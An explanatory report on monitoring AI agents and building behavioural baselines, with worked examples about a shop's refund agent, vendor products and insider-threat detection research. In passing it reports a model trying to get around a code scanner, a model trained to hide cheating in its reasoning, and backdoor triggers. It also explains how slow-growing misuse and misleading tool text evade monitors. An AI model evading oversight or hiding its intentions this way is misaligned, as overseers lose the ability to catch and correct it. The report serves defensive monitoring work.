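One model, Gemma 4, wrote all the agents' messages and tool results in these records, and language models marked where the harm began. The test also didn't include attackers who adapt to the monitor. Detection rates in real use could be considerably lower.

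### Before the action or afterwards

A blocking monitor must judge an action before the action runs. Other monitors check actions while the agent keeps working, or review the record after the task ends.

Trajectory Guard takes 32 milliseconds per run on a graphics processor, while the four language models Advani compared it with took 557 to 892 milliseconds. *MCAIR* (2026), a paper on detecting unfaithful behaviour from a model's internal state, reports that language models take about 1 to 3 seconds to judge a run. The paper's detector takes less than a fifth of a millisecond once it has the internal data, but a company that rents a model over the internet usually can't get that data.

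Each of the shop's agents acts about every 12 seconds. If a blocking monitor took 2 seconds per action, an agent would manage 257 actions an hour instead of 300. Each agent issues about 15 refunds an hour, so checking only refunds would delay it by about 30 seconds an hour. A coding agent that acts every second would slow to a third of its speed if the monitor checked every action.

Computing cost depends mostly on how often the monitor rereads the record. Suppose a task has 200 steps of 500 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word). One reading at the end takes 100,000 tokens. A monitor that rereads everything so far at each step processes

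500 × (1 + 2 + … + 200) ≈ 10 million tokens,

or 100 times as much. At an assumed price of one dollar per million tokens, this comes to 10 dollars per task instead of 10 cents. Many providers charge less for text they have just processed, which narrows the gap.

| Monitor | Delay for the agent | Tokens read | What it can still prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks every action until it has judged it | About 2 seconds per action | 10 million | The flagged action and everything after it |
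| Reads along and checks every tenth action | None | 1 million | Later actions in the same run |
| Reviews the finished record | None | 100,000 | The same harm in later runs |

Short tasks cost much less to judge. In *MCAIR*'s tests, judging a full trajectory took about 5,000 tokens, and judging only the final answer took about 1,200. In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) paid about 6 dollars for nearly 27,000 calls to language models, which judged mostly short sessions. At that rate, one call for each of the shop's 6,000 hourly actions would cost about 1.30 dollars an hour, less than a few minutes of a reviewer's time.

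A second check isn't always worth even a small cost. *Cost-Aware Hierarchical Multi-Agent Ransomware Detection and Family Attribution* (2026) describes a system that sorts suspicious software and sends 31% of cases to a language model. Adding the language model doubled the average cost and raised the average decision time from 0.1 to 6.6 seconds, but improved F1 by only 0.004. Monitoring agents is a different task, but a second check can add little there too when the first is already good.

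How much a blocking monitor prevents depends on when the warning comes. When Kekatos and colleagues applied their rules to 1,931 successful attacks, the first alarm came before the final harmful call in 52% of cases and at that call in 18%, while the other 30% raised no alarm. A monitor that blocked each action until it had been checked could in principle have stopped the first two groups, about 70% of the attacks. If the verdict had arrived just after each action ran, it would have been too late for the 18%. If the agent had taken one more action before the verdict arrived, the monitor could have stopped at most about a quarter of the attacks, because the typical early warning came only one call ahead. These estimates probably overstate how many attacks a monitor could stop, since the rules mostly flag risky types of action, and harmless actions may have set off some of the early alarms.

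The advantage of later review is that the reviewer knows how the task turned out and can read many records together, which is how the shop would find 60 refunds spread over 60 tickets. It seems sensible to apply fast rules before every action, add a language model check before the few actions that can't be undone, and review the rest more slowly afterward.

### Long records and missing information

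Longer runs are harder to judge. Trajectory Guard's F1 score fell from 0.96 for runs of two to five steps to 0.87 for runs of eleven or more, because it compresses every run into 128 numbers, regardless of length. A language model doesn't compress runs this way, but it can still miss one important line among thousands.

Giving the monitor more history doesn't necessarily help. Xu cites an experiment in which an agent spread an attack over several code changes. Monitors that were just given more of the history did worse than one that kept track of suspicious links between the changes. Adding this tracker to a group of monitors reduced the share of gradual attacks that escaped detection from 93% to 47%. Another remedy is to have one model pick out relevant quotes and a second model judge them. Of the set-ups in the Oxford results above, this one (last row) timed its alarms on split-up goals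 best.

Language models also miss obvious errors if nobody tells them what to look for. In Xu's experiments, an assistant sometimes gave a user a value that belonged somewhere else, such as the blood group "O+" as a delivery address. Nine language models averaged 61% accuracy at telling these sessions from clean ones. Guessing would have scored 50%, and a 20-line program scored 100%. In a separate comparison, asking the models to check whether the value was the right kind for the field raised their average from 59% to 84%. The models, which ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are all well behind today's best. Newer models may do better, although Xu found no sign that the more capable of the nine did.

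Better instructions to a monitor can't make up for information missing from the record. If an assistant gives one customer another customer's plausible address, nothing in the conversation shows the mistake, so a monitor that reads only the conversation has to guess. The monitor needs the correct address from the database and a rule to compare the two. With both, all six models that Xu tested this way made no errors. With the correct value but no rule, accuracy was only 68%.

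### Vague assignments

A language model has little basis for judging whether a refund fits an assignment as vague as "keep customers satisfied". Written policies have the same problem. Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge that Sapien will write a broad policy for a vague request, which may permit harmful calls.

The simplest response is to have the agent ask for clarification before it starts, which interrupts people once per task rather than once per action. Limits that don't depend on the assignment also help. For example, a cap of 1,500 euros an hour applies no matter how anyone interprets "customer satisfaction".

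### Misleading text

A monitor that reads the whole trajectory also reads any text that outsiders have put into it. Text that misleads the agent may mislead the monitor too, particularly if both run on similar models. Claude Code's classifier avoids much of this because Anthropic removes tool results from its input. But removing tool results can also remove context a monitor needs, such as the attachment on customer 4471's ticket that would explain why the agent suddenly proposed a refund.

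Sapien lets outside text supply a value for a check, such as the price of an order, but not change the check itself. An attacker may still supply a false value, which is why Kekatos and colleagues had to tie each value to its proper source. If the monitor is a language model, a company can clearly separate the outside text from the instructions and ask for a verdict on the agent's action. This makes manipulation harder but doesn't rule it out, so it is worth having at least one rule that doesn't depend on a language model's reading of the text.

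### Stated reasoning

OpenAI's model wrote in both its comments and its reasoning that it was trying to get around the scanner. That made the attempt easy for a monitor to detect, but other agents may be less open, and training can make them hide more. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that when they penalised a model for reasoning that revealed cheating, it learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating.

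Some monitors avoid the problem by ignoring the agent's reasoning. TraceAegis uses only tool calls and their results, and the rules that Kekatos and colleagues tested also leave out the reasoning. They miss useful evidence when an agent admits what it is doing. A monitor can instead read the reasoning, treat an admission as strong evidence of a problem, and check an innocent explanation against the rest of the record, such as the customer's message.

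## How is normal behaviour defined for an agent or a service account?

A behavioural baseline is a model of what an identity normally does, and security software uses it to flag departures. The monitors in the previous section mostly judge one run at a time, while a baseline covers weeks of activity. It can therefore reveal that the shop's agent issued five times as many large refunds on Tuesday as on a normal day, even if every ticket looked ordinary. It works without access to the agent's assignment or reasoning. But it can only show that behaviour is unusual, and normal behaviour is hard to define for an agent whose work differs from ticket to ticket.

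### Building a baseline

The first step is to choose features, the properties of behaviour to measure. For the support agent, these could be volume (refunds per day), timing (the hours it works), systems (the databases and tools it uses), order (which action follows which) and destinations (who receives its emails and refunds).

The software then gathers a history for each feature. In Sentinel, a security product from Microsoft, the length of this history depends on what is being checked. Sentinel looks back 180 days to decide whether a user is performing an action for the first time, 10 days to decide whether the action is uncommon for that user, and 7 days to spot a burst of similar operations. A short history adapts quickly when somebody's job changes, but it can trigger alerts about things a user does every few months. Even 180 days can be too short. Help Net Security describes an authorised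 user at a healthcare organisation who might log in several times in three months and then stay away for up to a year. The shop would have the same problem with an agent that only closes the annual accounts.

Next, the software compares new activity with the history. Microsoft's *Advanced threat detection with User and Entity Behavior Analytics* describes comparisons with the user's own past, the user's peers and the whole organisation. Sentinel ranks the user's 20 closest peers by the security groups and mailing lists they share with the user, and gives small groups more weight. The support agent's obvious peers are the shop's other 19 agents.

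The software scores each departure from normal behaviour. Sentinel calculates two scores, one for how unusual a single event is and one for how unusual several events are together. When a user performs an operation in Microsoft's cloud for the first time, the first score is high, but the second is low because people often do new things and most of them are harmless.

Finally, the software needs a threshold above which a score raises an alert. Splunk, which sells a similar product, describes detections that automatically adjust their thresholds to reduce false positives and exclude behaviour known to be safe. Excluding that behaviour also hides any misuse that looks like it. If the shop silences refund alerts during a product recall, it has to turn them back on afterwards.

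### From users to programs and back

Early systems built these profiles for people. In 1987, Dorothy Denning proposed detecting break-ins by comparing each user's activity with a statistical profile of that user. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996), Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues instead built profiles of programs from recorded system calls, which are requests to the operating system for actions such as opening or reading a file. An agent's tool calls are roughly analogous to a program's system calls.

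For each call, their software listed which calls had followed it one place later, two places later and so on during normal operation. It then counted the pairs in a new run that weren't on the list. In one example, which looks three places ahead, replacing one call in a sequence of eight creates four mismatches out of a possible 18, or 22%.

The main test was on sendmail, a program that delivers email. The researchers sent 112 messages to cover every normal use they could think of. These produced more than 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 distinct pairs, and almost no new pairs appeared after the first 3,000 calls. Normal behaviour was therefore much less varied than it could have been. When the researchers compared other programs with sendmail's profile, using sequences of six calls, roughly 5–32% of the pairs didn't match.

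Successful attacks on sendmail stood out much less, with mismatches of 0.3–4.2%. A forwarding loop, an error in which two accounts keep sending each other the same message, reached 1.8%. This was higher than some of the attacks, so the size of a departure was a poor guide to harm. The test also gives no false-positive rate for a working mail server, because the researchers had added every mismatch from normal test messages to the profile, so those messages could no longer raise an alarm.

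Forrest and colleagues expected the method to work for many programs because most code is static and makes its system calls at fixed places. This assumption fails for AI agents because, although their scaffolding is ordinary code, the model's output determines the tool calls.

Lee, Stolfo and Chan (1997) extended the work by training machine-learning models on normal and attacked runs of sendmail. Commercial products later combined the two traditions, profiling people as well as machines and software accounts. The research firm Gartner named this category user and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA). Microsoft says Gartner's description inspired the design of Sentinel.

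### An order baseline for the support agent

Forrest and colleagues checked only whether a pattern had occurred before. They suggested that one could also use frequencies in a Markov chain, a model where the probability of the next step depends only on the current one.

Suppose the shop's logs show that the support agent issues a refund after 8% of its lookups and exports the customer's records after 2%. After a refund, it replies to the customer 95% of the time. After an export, it sends the file to an outside address 50% of the time. (These figures are illustrative.) Multiplying the probabilities tells the shop how often a lookup leads to each sequence, and taking the negative natural logarithm turns this into a surprise score, which is higher for rarer sequences:

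lookup, refund, reply: 0.08 × 0.95 = 0.076, surprise = −ln(0.076) ≈ 2.58

lookup, export, send: 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01, surprise = −ln(0.01) ≈ 4.61

With a threshold of 4, the monitor would flag the export but not the refund. Every extra step adds to the surprise, so the monitor should compare sequences of the same length or use the average per step. A step that has never occurred has a probability of zero, which makes the surprise infinite. A common fix is to add a small number to every count.

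The export may be rare but legitimate, for instance because some customers ask for copies of their invoices. Each of the shop's agents issues about 15 refunds an hour. If refunds follow 8% of lookups, each agent makes about 190 lookups an hour. The 20 agents together would then export and send records about 38 times an hour, and the monitor would flag every instance.

Improper refunds are a bigger problem because the baseline contains only the order of the steps. When the agent refunded customer 4471, who had only asked for a delivery date, it looked up the order, issued the refund and replied. That order is normal, so it scores 2.58, the same as a refund for a lamp that really was broken. Forrest and colleagues also left out the details of each call, and they expected to miss an intruder who used somebody else's account.

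### A count baseline

Counting refunds can reveal what their order doesn't. In the earlier example, the bad run consisted of 60 refunds of 95 euros. Suppose an agent normally issues 12 refunds of more than 90 euros a day, with a standard deviation of 4 (a measure of how much the count varies from day to day). The score is the distance from the mean in standard deviations:

(60 − 12) / 4 = 12

A day with 60 such refunds is therefore 12 standard deviations above normal, and any sensible threshold would catch it. The result depends on counting only large refunds. An agent that works around the clock issues about 360 refunds of all sizes a day. If that total has a standard deviation of 40, the 48 extra refunds raise it by only 1.2 standard deviations, which is too little to stand out from ordinary daily variation.

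A persistent fault is much harder to detect. Say a badly written policy adds five improper refunds a day:

(17 − 12) / 4 = 1.25

Over 12 days, this costs the shop 5,700 euros, as much as the bad run. With a threshold of three standard deviations, the monitor would probably miss it every day. If daily counts follow a normal distribution, this threshold gives a false alarm about once every two years per agent, or once every five weeks across all 20. Lowering it to 1.25 would catch the fault on about half of all days, but it would also raise about two false alarms a day. (Real counts have busier days than a normal distribution predicts, so both thresholds would give more false alarms than this.)

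Adding up the evidence over time works better. If the days are independent, the average of 16 days has a standard deviation of 4 / √16 = 1, so an average of 17 is five standard deviations above normal. The shop does find out this way, but by then the agent has issued 80 improper refunds, worth 7,600 euros.

### A script, an integration and an agent

The same features are much more informative for some identities than for others. The shop has a script that writes a stock report every night, an integration that sends shipping details to a courier company, and the support agent:

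| Feature | Stock report script | Courier integration | Support agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | Nearly constant | Rises and falls with sales | Rises and falls with tickets |
| Timing | 2 a.m. | Whenever an order ships | Around the clock |
| Systems | Stock database | Order database and the courier's system | Depends on the ticket |
| Order | The same every night | The same for each parcel, apart from retries | Can differ even for identical tickets |
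| Destinations | One folder | One company | Any customer who writes in |
| What changes it | A programmer edits the script | Either company updates its software | A new model, prompt, tool or type of ticket |

If the script contacts an unfamiliar system, someone should investigate, because the script has no reason to. The integration needs some allowance for busy seasons and updates, but the order of its actions and its destinations are stable enough for a strict baseline. The support agent could legitimately email a hundred new addresses a day.

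Features that work for people may also be of little use for agents. In TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*, an executive at Exabeam, which sells behavioural monitoring, points out that activity at 3 a.m. isn't suspicious for an agent, and that an agent can contact dozens of services within seconds. Sentinel's features include a user's browser, country and internet provider, which would hardly ever change for an agent that runs in one data centre. They could still expose a thief who uses the agent's key from somewhere else. Existing baselines are probably better suited to detecting stolen credentials than the other three causes of a bad refund described at the start.

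An update can change an agent's behaviour overnight, so that its old baseline no longer applies. Suppose the old model issued a refund and then told the customer, but the new one tells the customer first. The sequence "lookup, reply, refund" used to be rare, so a baseline for the order of actions would flag all 300 refunds an hour, although nothing is wrong. Comparing each agent with its peers would avoid these false alarms, because all 20 agents changed at once. But for the same reason, it would miss a fault that the update introduced in all of them.

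The shop should therefore keep a separate baseline for each version of the model and instructions. Every new version then starts without a history.

### Agents with little or no history

Sentinel marks an account as new for 30 days, but how long a baseline takes to build depends on how much the agent does. The shop needs about 3,000 tickets to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of something that happens on one ticket in 1,000. Its support agents would handle that many in a day. A purchasing agent that places five orders a day would take 600 days to place 3,000, and by then its model would probably have changed several times.

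*Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls* (Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji, 1998) describes two ways to collect normal behaviour, which are deliberately running a program in as many ways as possible and recording it in real use. The shop can do something like the first by running a new version of its agent on last month's tickets, with a simulated payment system so that no money moves. This provides a baseline before release, but it covers only the kinds of tickets that came in last month. Another option is to start with the baseline of similar agents and replace it as the new agent's own history grows.

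Short-lived agents have no history of their own. The security chief of a software company told Abnormal AI, the firm behind the survey that Help Net Security covered, about AI activity that lasted 30 seconds on a virtual machine. A security team may see the network traffic from such activity but be unable to tell which agent produced it, particularly if another process created the agent for a single job.

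A sensible baseline here covers all agents in the same role. The sub-agent that looked up customer 4471's order existed for only eight seconds, but the shop may start thousands of lookup agents a week, and their combined record shows what such an agent normally does. To combine these records, the log has to include each agent's role and parent. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that detecting gradual change requires baselines that persist across sessions, and that current frameworks for running agents don't provide them. A company has to build these baselines itself, which it can do from a central log.

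### When the history is already faulty

A baseline describes what an identity has done, whether or not it should have done it. If the faulty refund policy was in place from the first day, the baseline is 17 large refunds a day, so that number never looks unusual.

A fault that starts later can also come to look normal. *From Noise to Signal* (2026), a paper on detecting anomalies in security logs, warns that statistical baselines may lose sensitivity when anomalous behaviour persists. Suppose the shop recalculates its mean from the past 30 days. A month after the fault began, the mean is 17 and the fault scores zero. When somebody corrects the policy, the count drops to 12, which is now 1.25 standard deviations below the mean, so the repair looks as unusual as the fault first did. An attacker can exploit this by starting small and increasing the number of refunds slowly enough that the baseline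 rises too.

Keeping an old baseline for comparison helps to detect slow changes. It doesn't help if refunds were already faulty in the old period, so the shop should first check a random sample of refunds from that period against the warehouse's records of returned lamps. Fifty refunds would probably be enough to reveal a fault that affects five in every 17.

An agent whose past behaviour looks normal can still have a backdoor, which is a behaviour that someone has trained into the model to start only when a certain trigger appears. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* argues that monitoring can't distinguish the triggered response from intended behaviour without knowledge of the trigger. This seems too strong, because if the trigger makes the support agent export the entire customer database, counting exported records would reveal it. The survey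 is right, though, if the trigger only makes the agent issue one more refund.

### Baselines for each type of task

The order baseline missed customer 4471's refund because it mixed all tickets together. The shop could keep a separate baseline for each type of ticket. Say the agent issues a refund after 60% of lookups on tickets about broken goods, but after only 0.1% on tickets about delivery dates. The same sequence of lookup, refund and reply then gets two very different scores:

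broken goods: −ln(0.6 × 0.95) ≈ 0.56

delivery date: −ln(0.001 × 0.95) ≈ 6.96

The second is well above the threshold of 4, so the monitor would flag the refund to customer 4471. This takes part of the assignment into account, which the simpler baseline ignored.

The monitor has to take the ticket's type from the customer's original message. If it relied on the agent's reason for the refund, "arrived broken", it would file the ticket under broken goods and give it a score of 0.56. A customer who falsely claims that a lamp is broken would also get a low score. The shop needs evidence from outside the ticket to detect this ordinary fraud, such as a photo or the returned lamp.

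Splitting the history also leaves less data for each type. With 50 ticket types, some will come up only a few times a month, too few for the shop to reliably estimate how often they lead to a refund. It could combine rare types with similar ones, but that could hide the differences it was looking for. An agent that takes open-ended requests, such as "sort out my inbox", may not have clear task types.

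### Declaring what is normal

A company can also write down in advance what an agent may do, an idea as old as the learned profiles. Forrest and colleagues contrast their method with work by George Fink, Karl Levitt and Calvin Ko, who formally specified which operations a program was allowed to perform. Forrest and colleagues preferred to learn from examples because this avoids having to work out a specification from the program's code.

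An AI agent has no code from which to derive its tool calls, but its job can be specified. A declared baseline for the support agent might contain the following rules:

- Open only the orders of the customer who wrote the ticket.
- Refund each order at most once, and never more than its price.
- Send messages only to that customer.
- Export records only when the ticket asks for a copy.

These rules apply from the agent's first ticket, and past faulty behaviour can't distort them. They also remain valid when the model changes, because the job stays the same. An alert identifies the rule that the agent broke, which is more useful to an investigator than a surprise score of 6.96. Sapien, the Google system described earlier, uses a language model to write such rules for each request.

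Like the narrower permissions, these rules still allow 60 improper refunds on 60 different orders, which a count baseline would catch. They also block a reply to a customer who writes from a new email address, unless someone anticipated that case.

A declared baseline of a few lines covers nearly everything the stock report script does, so there seems little reason to learn one. For the support agent, it makes sense to declare the outer limits and learn what is normal within them, such as how many large refunds it issues on a typical Monday. When an agent's assignment is vague, a company can declare little about its behaviour, and little of that behaviour stays constant enough to learn, which is a good reason to give the agent less access.

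### What vendors sell as agent behaviour analytics

Several security companies now offer baselines for AI agents, mostly as extensions of their UEBA products. The descriptions below are the companies' own.

Exabeam's *Agent Behavior Analytics*, a white paper on its product of the same name, sorts agents by whose behaviour the software should model. For chatbots such as ChatGPT, it models the person using them. For semi-autonomous tools such as Claude Code, it models how the agent carries out tasks across the different credentials it uses. It models an agent with its own user account as fully as it would an employee. According to Techzine's *Exabeam focuses on security for autonomous AI agents*, the product records what is normal for an agent in a specific role and flags access to systems outside the agent's task or to unusual amounts of sensitive data. Exabeam has also moved towards declared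 baselines. SecurityInfoWatch's *Exabeam Introduces Agent Behavior Verification to Strengthen AI Agent Security Before Deployment* (2026) reports that in June the company released tools that check an agent's configuration and permissions before deployment.

Securonix uses the name Agent and Entity Behaviour Analytics. In *Bringing agents into the picture*, its product chief, Hunt, lists data volume, unfamiliar repositories, rarely used tools and unusual hours as signs to look for. He concedes that a deviation may indicate misuse, a compromised agent, configuration drift or a legitimate change in how people use the agent. Unusual hours seem the least useful of these signs, for the reason the Exabeam executive gave.

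Microsoft's Entra ID Protection, which assesses the risk of accounts, also covers agents. It builds a baseline of each agent's activity and flags access to unfamiliar resources, sudden increases in sign-ins, failed attempts to gain access, and sign-ins on behalf of users who are themselves at risk. It uses these signs to rate each agent's risk as low, medium or high, and a standard policy automatically blocks agents with a high rating. However, all the detections are "offline", meaning that Microsoft calculates them after the event, so the block can come only after the suspicious sign-in. The detections also concern what an agent logs in to rather than what it does there, so they could miss an agent that issues improper refunds through its usual payment system.

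In November, CrowdStrike (2026) announced Agent Insider Threat Detection, which is meant to learn the normal behaviour of every agent and of the person who runs it, and to flag deviations even when the agent breaks no rule. CrowdStrike listed it for the fourth quarter, separately from the features available that day. DQ Channels reports that the software that would investigate such deviations is already on sale. Modelling the person too seems useful, since an agent may do something new only because that person has a new project. The product wouldn't reveal a steady fault that was present from the start and broke no rule, because the agent wouldn't be deviating from its normal behaviour.

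Many companies don't yet have baselines for their software accounts. In Abnormal AI's survey, 76.2% of respondents said their organisations maintained baselines for user sign-ins, compared with about half each for AI agents, integrations and service accounts. Nearly half said their organisations were not at all effective at establishing and maintaining baselines for agents, while about two in five said they were "very" or "extremely" effective. Few chose an answer in between, which suggests that respondents may have had quite different agents in mind, or different ideas of what a baseline is.

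About 72% also said they were better prepared to detect unusual behaviour from non-human identities than from people, which fits poorly with the lower coverage. They may have been thinking of scripts and integrations, which are more predictable than people. Abnormal AI has an interest in the subject, since it extended its own behavioural detection to AI agents in September (Blake, 2026, *Abnormal AI Expands Detection to AI Agents and Cloud*).

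## How well do behavioural baselines detect misuse and misbehaviour?

A behavioural baseline can flag most harmful activity and still produce alerts that are nearly all false, because harmful activity is rare. Suppose a company's agents run a million sessions, 10 of them harmful. The baseline has a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, so it flags 9 of the harmful sessions and about 10,000 of the harmless ones. Its precision, the share of alerts that concern harmful sessions, is

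9 / (9 + 10,000) ≈ 0.09%

An investigator would have to open about 1,100 alerts to find one harmful session. Lowering the false-positive rate to 0.01% would cut false alerts to about 100 and raise precision to about 8%. Raising the detection rate to 100% instead would add one true alert.

Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) argues that the false-positive rate matters far more than the detection rate in software that detects break-ins. People commit the base-rate fallacy when they judge an alarm by the detector's accuracy and forget how rare the event is. Axelsson's example is a small computer installation with a million log records a day and two break-ins, each of which leaves traces in 10 records. Even if the detector caught every trace, it would need a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. If it caught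 only 70% of the traces at the same false-positive rate, 58% of its alarms would still be real.

Axelsson knew of no experiments on how many false alarms security staff tolerate. Based on research on control rooms in power stations and paper mills, he thought most operators would have lost faith in an alarm by the time half of its warnings were false.

He also expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers write more log records without attracting more intruders. This is only partly true of agents. Key theft doesn't increase when an agent makes more lookups, but an agent that oversteps once in 10,000 actions will overstep more often if it takes more actions. Some kinds of harm are also common. In the earlier example, the faulty refund policy caused 5 of every 17 large refunds.

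### Simulated employees

Much of the research on misuse of legitimate access concerns employees, or "insiders". Companies rarely share real cases, so researchers mostly use the CERT data, simulated logs from Carnegie Mellon University that cover logins, emails, files, web visits and devices. According to *Insight-LLM* (2025), release 4.2 of the data contains 1,000 employees and 32.8 million activities over about a year and a half. Experts added 7,316 abnormal activities to the logs of 70 of these employees.

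About one activity in 4,500 is therefore harmful, but one employee in 14 is an insider. A detector with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate would have a precision of 2% if it judged activities and 87% if it judged employees, so a precision figure means little without the unit. The shop can likewise judge either each action or each agent's whole day. At a false-positive rate of 1%, one verdict per agent per day gives its 20 agents a false alert every five days, which somebody could investigate. One verdict per action gives 1,440 false alerts a day. However, the daily verdict comes later and leaves the investigator with 7,200 actions to look through.

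*A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) reports results per employee on part of release 4.2. Its system found 81% of the insiders, and 58% of the people it flagged were insiders. These figures are consistent with the system catching 57 of 70 insiders and flagging 42 innocent employees, which would be at least 4.5% of the innocent employees. At that rate, a company with 1,000 employees and one insider would get about 45 false alerts, and the system's precision would fall from 58% to below 2%.

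Other studies report the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1. The AUROC doesn't depend on how rare harmful cases are, so it is convenient for comparing detectors, but it is a poor guide to the alerts an analyst would receive.

It can also hide what the detector has learned. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (Angdembay, 2026) trained a language model on written summaries of employees' ordinary days, then scored each new day by how badly the model predicted its summary. Each summary included the day's activities and a profile of the employee, with their place in the organisation and simulated personality. The AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.84 when the score counted only the activities instead of the whole summary.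 Part of the original score had measured the employee's profile rather than their behaviour.

The usual AUROC doesn't show this, because 99.5% of its comparisons were between different people's days. An analyst who receives an alert about Ana needs to know whether the day was unusual for Ana. Angdembay therefore also compared each insider's harmful days only with that person's own normal days. This AUROC was 0.68 with the profile and 0.85 without it.

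Even an AUROC of 0.85 is modest for a task with so few harmful cases. If the scores of harmful and normal days followed bell curves of equal width (an assumption for illustration), a detector with this AUROC would catch about 19% of the harmful days at a false-positive rate of 1%, and about 1% of them at a false-positive rate of 0.01%.

### How tests flatter detectors

Researchers test a detector on data they have kept out of its training. If they choose that data at random, they may train the detector on events from May and test it on events from March. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) points out that such a test can show whether a model separates two kinds of event, but not whether it will work on future events. *Insight-LLM* avoids this problem by training on data from 2010 and testing on data from the first half of 2011.

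Choosing which months to include can also improve a detector's results. *Insider Threat Detection Using GCN and Bi-LSTM* (2025) uses the same division by year for one release of the CERT data. For the larger release 6.2, it keeps only selected months, which contain all the insider activity, and uses 70% of that data for training and 30% for testing. A security team can't narrow its search this way because it doesn't know in advance which months will contain misuse.

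Harmful cases are so rare that researchers often add artificial ones that closely resemble them. If they do this before dividing the data into training and test sets, near-copies of the test cases end up in the training set. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* calls this the most common defect in the detection literature. *MambaITD* (2025), another CERT study, correctly adds artificial cases only to the training set.

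Smaller mistakes in preparing the data can also change a detector's measured performance. *Multi-View Fusion for Encrypted C2 Detection* (2026) tests detectors of network traffic between infected computers and the attackers who control them. In that study, deliberately breaking the rule that every preparation step must learn only from the training data changed the F1 score by 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1.

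In the same study, 55.1% of the test cases were attacks, which according to the paper makes its precision and F1 optimistic. A detector that catches 90% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless cases would have a precision of 99% on such a test set, but only 0.09% if 10 sessions in a million were harmful.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is misleading in the other direction. A monitor that never raised an alert would be correct on 99.999% of the million sessions, compared with 99% for the baseline.

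*ADSAGE* (2020) found CERT results hard to compare because researchers used different measures and divided the data differently. The highest AUROC at the time, 0.99, came from a study that used a small part of the data and included whether the employee later quit, which no company would know in advance. Among studies that reported both detection and false-positive rates, the best caught 86% of threats but also flagged 20% of harmless cases, or 200,000 false alarms per million harmless cases.

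A more careful design trains only on normal behaviour, since a company usually has few examples of misuse. *Signal Decomposition Reveals Structure in Insider Threat Detection under Sparse Temporal Data* (2026) keeps all harmful periods for the test and leaves a gap between them and the normal periods. This prevents the attack from leaking into training, but a company can't remove an attack from its history until it has discovered the attack. The gap also excludes the days around an attack, when it may be hardest to tell whether a person's behaviour is still normal.

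The CERT data have weaknesses that dividing them differently cannot fix. *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector that Google uses on its own employees, and argues that the simulated employees in the CERT data are too predictable. The simulation draws harmless activity at random from fixed probabilities, whereas real employees do many odd things for good reasons. False-positive rates measured on the CERT data are therefore probably lower than they would be on real employees. *OrgForge-IT* (2026), which presents a rival dataset, adds that the CERT data contain no social engineering (tricking people into giving access) and predate language models. The data also lack the chat threads and work tickets that fill a modern company's records.

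### Sommer and Paxson's argument

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson observed that companies rarely used machine learning to find anomalies in their networks, although researchers had studied this extensively and machine learning worked well elsewhere. They argued that this was because intrusion detection is a harder kind of problem.

Machine learning is good at recognising things that resemble its examples. A spam filter learns from both spam and ordinary mail, but an anomaly detector learns only from normal activity and has to treat everything else as suspicious. This works only if its examples cover nearly all normal activity, and they rarely do because normal network traffic varies so much.

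Errors also matter more in detecting attacks than in recommending books, where a shop loses little by making a wrong suggestion. A false alarm takes up an analyst's time, and a missed attack can be disastrous. The detector reports that something is unusual, but the analyst needs to know what it means and whether it matters. Sommer and Paxson call this the semantic gap. Realistic test data are also scarce, and attackers can adapt to the detector.

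Sommer and Paxson recommended that researchers use anomaly detection to look for a narrow class of attacks, and that they work out why a detector succeeds or fails instead of only reporting its score.

Most of this seems to apply at least as strongly to AI agents. A support agent's steps vary from ticket to ticket, and a new model can change them suddenly. But a company can log what an agent was assigned to do, which nobody can do for network traffic, so the semantic gap may be easier to narrow.

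### Google's mock insiders

Google's detector, Facade, is the best answer to Sommer and Paxson among the systems described here. Google has used it since 2018 to look for employees who open documents, database tables or internal websites that people like them don't normally open.

For each access, Facade computes two lists of numbers. One represents the employee through their colleagues, based on shared meetings, code reviews, managers and cost centres. The other represents the resource, such as a document, table or site, through the people who have opened it before. Training moves the two lists together for accesses that happened and apart for random pairings of employees and resources. A large distance between the lists therefore gives a high score, which means the employee would be unlikely to open that resource. An advertising specialist who opened the plans for an unreleased phone would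 get a higher score than an engineer on the phone team.

The random pairings answer Sommer and Paxson's first objection by giving the model examples of a second class. The model can then learn to distinguish two kinds of access, without examples of real attacks, instead of treating everything unfamiliar as an anomaly.

To test Facade, Google had 15 employees spend two weeks looking for sensitive information outside their normal work. They chose from four scenarios, such as gathering plans for the company's next device, and decided what to open. Investigators later matched 980 logged events to these mock attacks. The same logs record about 10 billion events a year, even after Google removes most repetitions.

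Judging events one at a time worked poorly. If analysts had audited the most suspicious event in every 100,000, or about 270 a day, they would have seen four of the 980 attack events, all from the device scenario. Auditing one in 10,000, or about 2,700 a day, would have revealed three of the four scenarios, but Kantchelian and colleagues considered this prohibitively expensive.

Google did better by ranking people instead. Each day, Facade scored everyone's activity over the previous seven days. For the test, Google assumed analysts would then audit the ten highest-ranked people they hadn't audited in the past week. With ten audits a day, Facade found three or four of the 15 mock insiders.

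Kantchelian and colleagues describe this as a false-positive rate below 0.01%. That is correct, but it mostly follows from the budget, because ten audits a day among more than 100,000 people can't produce a higher rate. Facade missed 11 or 12 of the 15 planted insiders, which is a more informative result. If the audits ran for the two weeks of the exercise, there were 100 to 140 of them, so at least 96% would have concerned innocent people, even with 15 insiders planted in the company.

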